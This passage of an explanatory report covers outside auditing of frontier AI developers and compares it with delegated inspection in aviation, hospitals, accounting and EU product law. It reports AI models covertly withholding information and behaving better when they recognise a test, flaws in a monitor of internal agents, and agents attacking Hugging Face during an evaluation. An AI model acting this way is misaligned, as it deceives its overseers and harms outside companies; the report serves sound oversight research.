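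AAL-4, which draws on arms control, is meant to satisfy a reader who believes the company will cheat whenever it can. That reader might be a rival government, if China and the United States agreed on limits for AI. Auditors would need to know what every large group of chips was doing, but hardware that could prove this reliably is still under development.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of practice when they wrote, and they cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic as one of the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The estimated prices are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so getting access and finding skilled staff are likely to be harder than paying for the audits.

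A higher level means a more thorough audit, not a safer company. An auditor could complete an AAL-3 audit and conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards were very poor. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would carry out these audits. That doesn't make the scheme wrong, but it is a reason why buyers and regulators should help decide which level a given risk requires.

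### What evaluators have been allowed to see

Evaluators usually describe their access by how far they can see into the model. With black-box access, they can only ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its chain of thought. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity. An evaluator may also need information from outside the model, such as training data, source code and company records.

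An appendix to the paper by Brundage and colleagues shows how little access most evaluators had before 2026. Many used the public interface or briefly tested an unreleased model, rarely starting more than a few weeks before its launch. They almost never saw training data, the model's inner workings or even basic documents about how the company had trained it. The deepest access given to non-profits included some internal documents, the model's chain of thought, a version of the model without safeguards, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

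Practical problems used up some of the time evaluators had. Companies limited how many questions an evaluator could send, and some faults in the interface appeared only after hours of testing. A provider might update the model halfway through, or switch to a weaker version when its servers were busy, without telling the evaluator. Companies also often would not promise to keep the test questions out of the training data for future models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.

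OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered subjects such as deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Some of its arrangements have been very narrow. In 2025, shortly before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked METR to review its experiments on whether a malicious user could retrain the model to become dangerous. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited which ones were in scope, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its account of the review for approval.

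Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that there was no common framework for describing evaluators' access, and they propose a taxonomy that contracts and laws could use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a developer and an evaluator could both claim in good faith to be following the code.

### Evaluators inside the companies

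In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to its own employees', and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can follow up an odd result, read related documents and ask the people who wrote them. They can also watch how the company behaves over several months, not only when it is at its best.

Anthropic carried out part of its promise in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages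 its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This helps METR guard against misuse of the redactions, although readers must still trust its account of evidence they cannot see. No one has published an AAL rating for the arrangement. METR's access looks at least as deep as AAL-2 requires, but the restriction on model architecture would keep the arrangement below AAL-3.

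Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, but those in the middle tier receive less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

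OpenAI's first embedded evaluation began before these promises. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, always with an escort. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators also published a broad summary, but could not say in it what OpenAI had removed.

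OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table is based on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and an account by Mother Jones. A dash marks terms that neither account gives. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one stage of training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Length | Publication |
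|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; staff chosen by OpenAI | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records | — | — |
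| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; staff approved by OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings to monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — | General findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

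METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. A second METR assessment would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but still depends on agreement about its scope. Apollo, which has the most detailed terms, will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard tests bring it out, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be visible. Apollo can suggest which employees to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement.

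ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements don't fulfil Altman's broader promise. The assessors can't freely read the company's internal messages or talk to whomever they like, and thezvi points out that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An ordinary auditor would probably check that first. Goodfire's work also looks more like technical help for OpenAI than an audit.

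Even so, these are useful investigations by capable organisations, and no law required OpenAI to allow them. Apollo's four questions are more specific than anything in a management-system audit. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the planned second assessment by Transluce will show whether access grows.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model can similarly learn to recognize tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it, because its training may include many situations that look like tests.

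OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to read and reason about rules against covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise an evaluation may have affected these results.

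The researchers tested this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they added such remarks. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* concludes that the training may partly have taught the models how to behave in tests. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would disappear in ordinary use. But an auditor who saw only the final test scores would have missed the problem, which is a strong reason to insist on access to the chain of thought.

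Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial remedy, because that reasoning may not reflect what determines the model's behaviour. Records of real work are also useful. Apollo's new assessment includes OpenAI's internal use, where a model has less reason to expect a test. But these records cover only situations that have already occurred, so they provide little evidence about rare emergencies.

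### Expiry dates and overworked auditors

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for daily changes in the product. A finding would lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stopped being true, whereas a management certificate normally lasts three years.

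Constant checks would add to the work of a profession that has only a few hundred specialists. Evaluators already use AI to help, with mixed results. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated how the agents had behaved. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

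The investigators were right to disclose this, and a small team could hardly have read everything itself. But some of their conclusions depend on tools with faults like those they were investigating. A later audit could check a random sample of the agents' work by hand and publish the error rate, much as the Gujarat colleges rechecked a fifth of the pollution readings.

### When the test does the damage

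Testing an AI model can affect companies outside the test. In 2026, models under test reached the systems of real companies. OpenAI says that Irregular, a contractor that runs cybersecurity tests, meant to isolate one set of exercises from the internet, but a mistake in the test environment left them connected. ITPro also traces incidents at Anthropic and Meta to Irregular's errors. Developers that use the same specialist can benefit from its experience, but its mistakes can affect several of them.

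The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation of OpenAI's own agents. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the report on the attack is dated 26 August and covers the agents' collaboration as well as their behaviour and reasoning. Testing one agent at a time can't show how several will act together, and Greenblatt admitted that researchers lacked good methods for understanding such groups.

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is even partly right, an auditor should examine a developer's full record of incidents, not only those that became public. METR had published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It covers the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

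Stricter isolation would reduce the danger but could make the tests less informative, because a model may recognise a test more easily in a sealed environment with invented companies than on the open internet. Evaluators will sometimes have to accept a less realistic test because a more realistic one could harm strangers. For the most dangerous cyber tests, an accreditor could require someone outside the evaluation team to confirm that the environment is sealed before the test starts.

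### What a certificate could truthfully say

Given current methods, an honest certificate for a frontier model might read like this:

> From 2 to 20 November, an outside evaluator tested version 3.1 of this model with the safeguards then in use. Using the methods listed below, it found no sign that the model could reliably carry out the specified cyberattacks. The evaluator did not see the training data and relied on the company's statement that customers receive the same version. This certificate lapses if the company changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.

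This wording corresponds to AAL-1. It is too long for a label and does not tell a buyer whether the model is safe. But the evaluator could defend each sentence, and a buyer who read it would know which further questions to ask. With METR's access at Anthropic, an evaluator could remove some of the qualifications, for example by checking for itself which version customers receive.

Auditors can be more definite about a developer's conduct than about how dangerous its models are. They can confirm that the developer gave evaluators the promised number of days, completed its release checklist, corrected a fault by the agreed date and disclosed every incident in the records they examined. Auditors can verify these facts without an agreed measure of danger, and most of the facts will still be true after the developer next updates the model.

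## How governments delegate inspection in aviation, hospitals and accounting

Few governments employ enough people who understand AI to check whether developers keep their promises. Regulators in other fields have faced similar shortages and have delegated inspections required by law to private bodies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises aircraft makers' employees to approve parts of a design. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance schemes, accepts a private body's inspection of a hospital in place of a government one. In accounting, private firms audit listed companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

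| | Aviation | Hospitals | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | FAA | CMS | PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
| Who inspects | The manufacturer's employees for delegated work, FAA staff for the rest | The Joint Commission or a rival, or state inspectors | Audit firms check companies, and the PCAOB checks audit firms |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The hospital, unless it chooses a state inspection | The company pays its auditor; listed companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB |
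| What the government can see | Any record it knows to ask for | The private inspector's reports, most of them closed to the public | The auditor's working papers for a sample of audits |
| Sanctions | Grounding aircraft, fines, ending the delegation | Stopping Medicare payments, ending approval of the private inspector | Fines, bans, loss of registration |

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

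In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed the employees who act for the FAA. About 1,500 people did this work while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. These employees knew the aircraft far better than the FAA did, but Boeing controlled their pay and promotion.

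The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

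Boeing did not tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and that he judged the result catastrophic. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who carried out delegated duties for the FAA agreed to this.

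In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, but an international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The failures went beyond delegation, since FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, for instance over protection for the MAX's rudder cables. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed within five months.

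Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it and assign them advisers from its own staff. Those employees may contact the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

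An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible. In 2019 the FAA took back the final sign-off of each new MAX. In September 2025 it began returning part of that job to Boeing. Boeing and FAA staff issue certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

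### The Joint Commission and its missed faults

Hospital certification is called "accreditation". A hospital must meet CMS's safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, will pay it. In 1965 Congress let hospitals satisfy this requirement through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private non-profit founded by medical and hospital associations. Its inspectors usually visit every three years without warning.

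Hospitals can choose either private accreditation or a state inspection, so researchers can compare the two groups. Miranda Lam and colleagues (2018) studied 4.2 million older patients at 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them privately accredited. Among patients with medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, according to Healthcare Dive. This difference was not statistically significant. The death rate after surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted a smaller share of medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

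Ashish Jha, one of the study's authors, told the Wall Street Journal that wealthier hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people had assumed their results would be better (Advisory Board, 2018). The study weakens the claim that private inspection protects patients better. It cannot show that inspection is useless, because it compares two kinds of inspection.

Many other studies are more favourable to accreditation. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, says that 79% of 170 studies of accreditation or certification had positive results, and argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair, although mortality is also a reasonable measure of hospital accreditation. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*,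 identified 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five did not. Well-run hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation or score well on it, much as well-managed forests were in Mexico.

Hospital staff seem to take extra care while inspectors are present. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* compared Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with admissions in the three weeks before and after. About 7.0% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% at other times. The difference disappeared once the inspectors had left.

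CMS checked the Joint Commission's work by having state inspectors visit a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the private inspection. Congress's Government Accountability Office (2004) reviewed 500 of these second visits from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them in 123, or 78%. Some may have arisen between the two visits, though 60 days is a short time for so many. Many of the deficiencies concerned buildings and fire safety, which would rarely affect the death rates in a study like Lam's.

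CMS could do little about these results because Congress had written the Joint Commission's status into law. A 2008 statute removed that privilege, and the Joint Commission now has to apply for CMS's approval like its competitors. The public still cannot read most of its inspection reports. In 2017, CMS proposed making accreditors publish their inspection reports but withdrew the plan, citing a law that restricts disclosure.

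### Accounting after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. At the time, the accounting profession relied on peer review, in which large firms examined one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of the bankruptcy.

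Congress replaced this system with the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its standards and budget. It sets audit standards, inspects firms and punishes violations, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* explains. Listed companies and broker-dealers fund it through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot threaten to withhold the money.

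A firm has to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a listed company. Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms didn't do audits* (2026) reports that 60% of the 1,444 firms registered at the end of 2025 did none of the audits that the board oversees. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most smaller ones at least once every three years.

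Inspectors select some audits at random but most by risk, then examine the auditor's work. The first part of their report lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct, as the board's report on Deloitte points out (PCAOB, 2026). The published rates probably exaggerate how common deficient audits are, because inspectors look for risky ones. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

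| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The reports also contain criticisms of each firm's quality-control system. The board publishes these only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to act.

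For serious violations, the board can fine firms, ban individuals and cancel registrations. Its largest fine was $25 million, imposed on KPMG's Dutch firm for cheating in internal training exams, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB enforcement higher during Biden years than Trump's first term* (2025). Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall* reports that penalties in cases about audit work halved to $17.6 million in 2025. Brattle found that 98% of that year's penalties came before the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July.

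### A watchdog under new management

The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced four of the five board members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by about half, though the SEC's chairman called the board's mission "crucial" (CFO Dive). The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and promises to detect poor audits faster (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In June the board proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

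The new members approved the favourable 2025 inspection reports. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that the firms could have improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17% for the four largest firms. Their average rate was 8%. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed some, though he admits that this is speculation.

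According to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* (2026), the new members arrived after the 2025 inspections. They could therefore have softened the final reports, but not the inspections themselves. Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which is slight evidence against the board having favoured the most powerful firms, although the same pattern would appear if it had become lenient towards everyone. Outsiders can't determine whether leniency explains the improvements because the law keeps the draft findings secret.

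### What public inspection adds

Inspectors often visit workplaces soon after a run of accidents. Injuries would tend to fall afterwards even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of inspections. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by randomly selecting some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

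Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages or sales. In a 2023 study of federal inspections, the same three researchers found that serious injuries fell 9% over five years. They estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

California's inspectors could order repairs and impose fines, and they could see an unguarded machine. An AI inspector would have more trouble finding the hazard. The study also compares public inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show that public inspectors outperform private ones. But it is good evidence that visits from officials with legal powers can reduce harm without visible damage to the firms. A government that delegates all inspection may lose that benefit.

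### What a government should keep

A government that delegates inspection still needs experts who can recognise a bad one. The FAA had too few for the number of Boeing employees it oversaw, and its managers sometimes ignored the specialists it had. Agencies also lose expertise when they stop doing inspections themselves. State inspectors keep their expertise partly because they still inspect hospitals that have no private accreditation.

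Repeating a sample of inspections shows whether a private inspector can be trusted. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services did this and learned how much the Joint Commission was missing when it inspected hospitals. Researchers in Gujarat used the same method to check pollution auditors. The sample has to be secret so that the inspector can't prepare for the check. KPMG hired former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and used leaked lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and some of its staff revised the paperwork for those audits beforehand. The firm paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019.

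The government also needs to see the raw findings, before the inspected company or its inspector decides what is worth reporting. FAA officials depended on Boeing's account of MCAS and never saw the pilot's alarming simulator result. PCAOB inspectors can read the working papers behind an audit opinion, though China refused them full access until 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors open to PCAOB inspection were more likely than auditors in countries that blocked the inspectors to warn that a client might fail. These countries differ in other ways, but the result suggests auditors work more carefully when someone may read their files.

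Finally, somebody has to be able to dismiss a poor inspector. Before the 2008 law, CMS could prove that the Joint Commission missed serious faults but could not end its role. The legal power to dismiss an inspector may still be hard to use if there are few replacements. The Joint Commission accredited about 85% of the privately accredited hospitals in Lam's study, and no competitor could take over that work quickly. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained, and regulators have had reason to fear losing another. AI has so few specialised evaluators that removing one could leave a developer without a qualified auditor for some risks.

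### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a version of the PCAOB for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those that do poor work. It could also fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for specialists.

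The overseer could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access the first auditor had. This goes further than the PCAOB's usual method of reviewing the first auditor's work. By itself, it would not change who hires the auditor. More than twenty years after Enron, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Published deficiency rates would be much less useful for AI audits. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025, enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each had one audit a year, a single poor audit would raise the deficiency rate from zero to 17%. The overseer would have to publish detailed accounts of individual audits instead. It would also need criteria for judging the audits, but AI auditors have nothing as settled as the accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues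 suggest fixing the general goals of an audit while letting the methods change with the technology.

The PCAOB's recent history shows that a government can weaken an overseer without abolishing it if the government approves the overseer's standards and controls its board. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues propose diverse funding, a board on which several governments could appoint and remove members, and significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

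The proposal for a board appointed by several governments would be hard to carry out in the United States. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down rules that protected PCAOB members from dismissal, because the rules left the president with too little control over officials who enforce the law. Such a board would probably face a similar objection if it tried to fine American auditors. An international body could instead write the standards and repeat audits, while each country's regulator kept the power to punish.

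Such a body could start work before any legislature acts, if developers agreed to admit a second team. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They estimate that the simplest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Repeating one at each of the Accord's six companies would therefore cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, or at most about 1% of the PCAOB's annual budget.

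## How European law relies on private standards and certifiers

In the American examples, private bodies mostly inspected firms against rules that a public authority had written or approved. The European Union goes further and asks private standards bodies to write much of the detail behind its product laws. It has done this since 1985 for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act extends the method to software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers.

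### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

Before 1985, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules for one product after another, which could take years. A reform that year, called the New Approach, split the work between legislators and standards bodies. Legislators now set "essential requirements", which state a goal but not how to reach it. A law may require, for instance, that small parts of a toy not choke a toddler. The Commission then asks a recognised European standards body, usually CEN or CENELEC, for a standard that engineers can test against, such as a rule that no loose part may fit inside a test cylinder. A committee drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote, much as they do at ISO.

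The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A product made to this harmonised standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. An authority can still act against a dangerous product, but it has to show what is wrong with the product. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

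A firm may prove that its product complies with the law without following the standard. Few do, because they would have to persuade each inspector separately. National standards bodies must also withdraw any of their own standards that conflict with the European one, so a manufacturer can design a product once and sell it in every member state.

### When a notified body must check

Each product law also specifies who checks the product. For low-risk goods, the manufacturer tests its own product, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. For riskier goods, the manufacturer must hire a notified body, which is a certifier designated by a member state. For example, a manufacturer needs a notified body for a breast implant but usually not for a simple bandage.

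Toys need outside certification only in some cases. A toy maker that follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant risks can declare conformity itself, but one that departs from them needs a notified body to examine a sample. Following the standards therefore saves the maker the notified body's fee and the work of showing in some other way that the toy meets the legal requirements.

Where the law does require a notified body, the manufacturer chooses and pays it, as under the White House Accord. The manufacturer can choose one in any member state, and the certificate is valid in all of them. A patient in Spain may therefore depend on a certifier in Germany that Spanish officials have never inspected.

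### The PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, had been PIP's notified body since 1997.

The 1993 medical devices directive required TÜV Rheinland to assess PIP's quality-management system, examine the implants' design file and check periodically that PIP still followed the system. The directive allowed surprise visits but did not require them. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial silicone. The auditors never tested an implant or inspected PIP's business records. If they had compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought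 with the number of implants it sold, they might have uncovered the fraud.

In 2000 a US Food and Drug Administration inspector found serious manufacturing faults at the same plant, although that visit concerned saline implants. French officials discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

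A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In another PIP case in 2020, however, the German court accepted that a careless notified body could owe patients damages. French courts disagreed for years before the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has always said, correctly, that PIP deceived it too, but a certifier that can detect only honest mistakes gives patients little protection.

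The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made several of these options mandatory. Notified bodies must audit a manufacturer's quality system at least once a year, make a surprise visit at least every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor must leave a client after three years. National authorities and the Commission now assess notified bodies jointly, and expert panels review how notified bodies judged the clinical evidence for some of the riskiest implants.

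These changes would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier. Fewer notified bodies qualified under the stricter rules, so manufacturers faced long queues, and the EU had to give them until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates for many existing devices.

### Why most high-risk AI systems need no outside certifier

The AI Act puts its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment, or because it serves one of the listed purposes in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement.

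AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, so the notified body that assesses a medical device also assesses its AI. In seven of the eight listed areas, the provider checks its own system and signs the declaration. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), the provider may check its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

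Lawmakers explained in the Act's recitals that outside certification should stay limited, at least in the early years, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but AI posed different kinds of risk. That was a fair description of the market. A firm that certifies lifts has little idea how to test whether recruitment software treats older applicants unfairly, and there were few specialists to hire.

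The result still resembles the early years of Responsible Care, when chemical companies reported on themselves. A company that sells recruitment software will decide whether its own product discriminates, and a rejected applicant will rarely be able to tell. Unlike the chemical programme, the AI Act lets national authorities inspect and fine companies, but they will usually do so only after the product is on sale.

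Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a product can still count as high-risk if its maker followed harmonised standards and checked it internally. Some manufacturers had hoped that doing so would keep their products out of the high-risk category. Choosing an easier checking procedure does not remove the other duties.

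### JTC 21 and its late standards

CEN and CENELEC created their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, which The European Files lists as risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards were due in April 2025.

The committee missed that date. The Commission then extended the deadline to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. A working paper from the Council of the EU gives the deadline as August 2026. Most of the standards were late, whichever date is correct.

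Some of the delay comes from AI itself, which is difficult to test. Galisai (2026) also points out that an AI system is usually one component of something larger. An error rate that is harmless in a shopping app could be intolerable in a hospital. Galisai therefore proposes general standards for procedures and evidence, with a separate profile for each sector that sets the thresholds. This is sensible, but even the complete set of general standards may not specify how accurate a hospital supplier's product has to be.

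In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up their work on standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the end of 2026. The committee would still hold a public consultation but could shorten the steps after it. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought this weakened the principle of consensus, and that some of the committee's own drafters expected it to do serious harm.

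A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the Commission's request is finished. By December 2026 the Official Journal had cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management.

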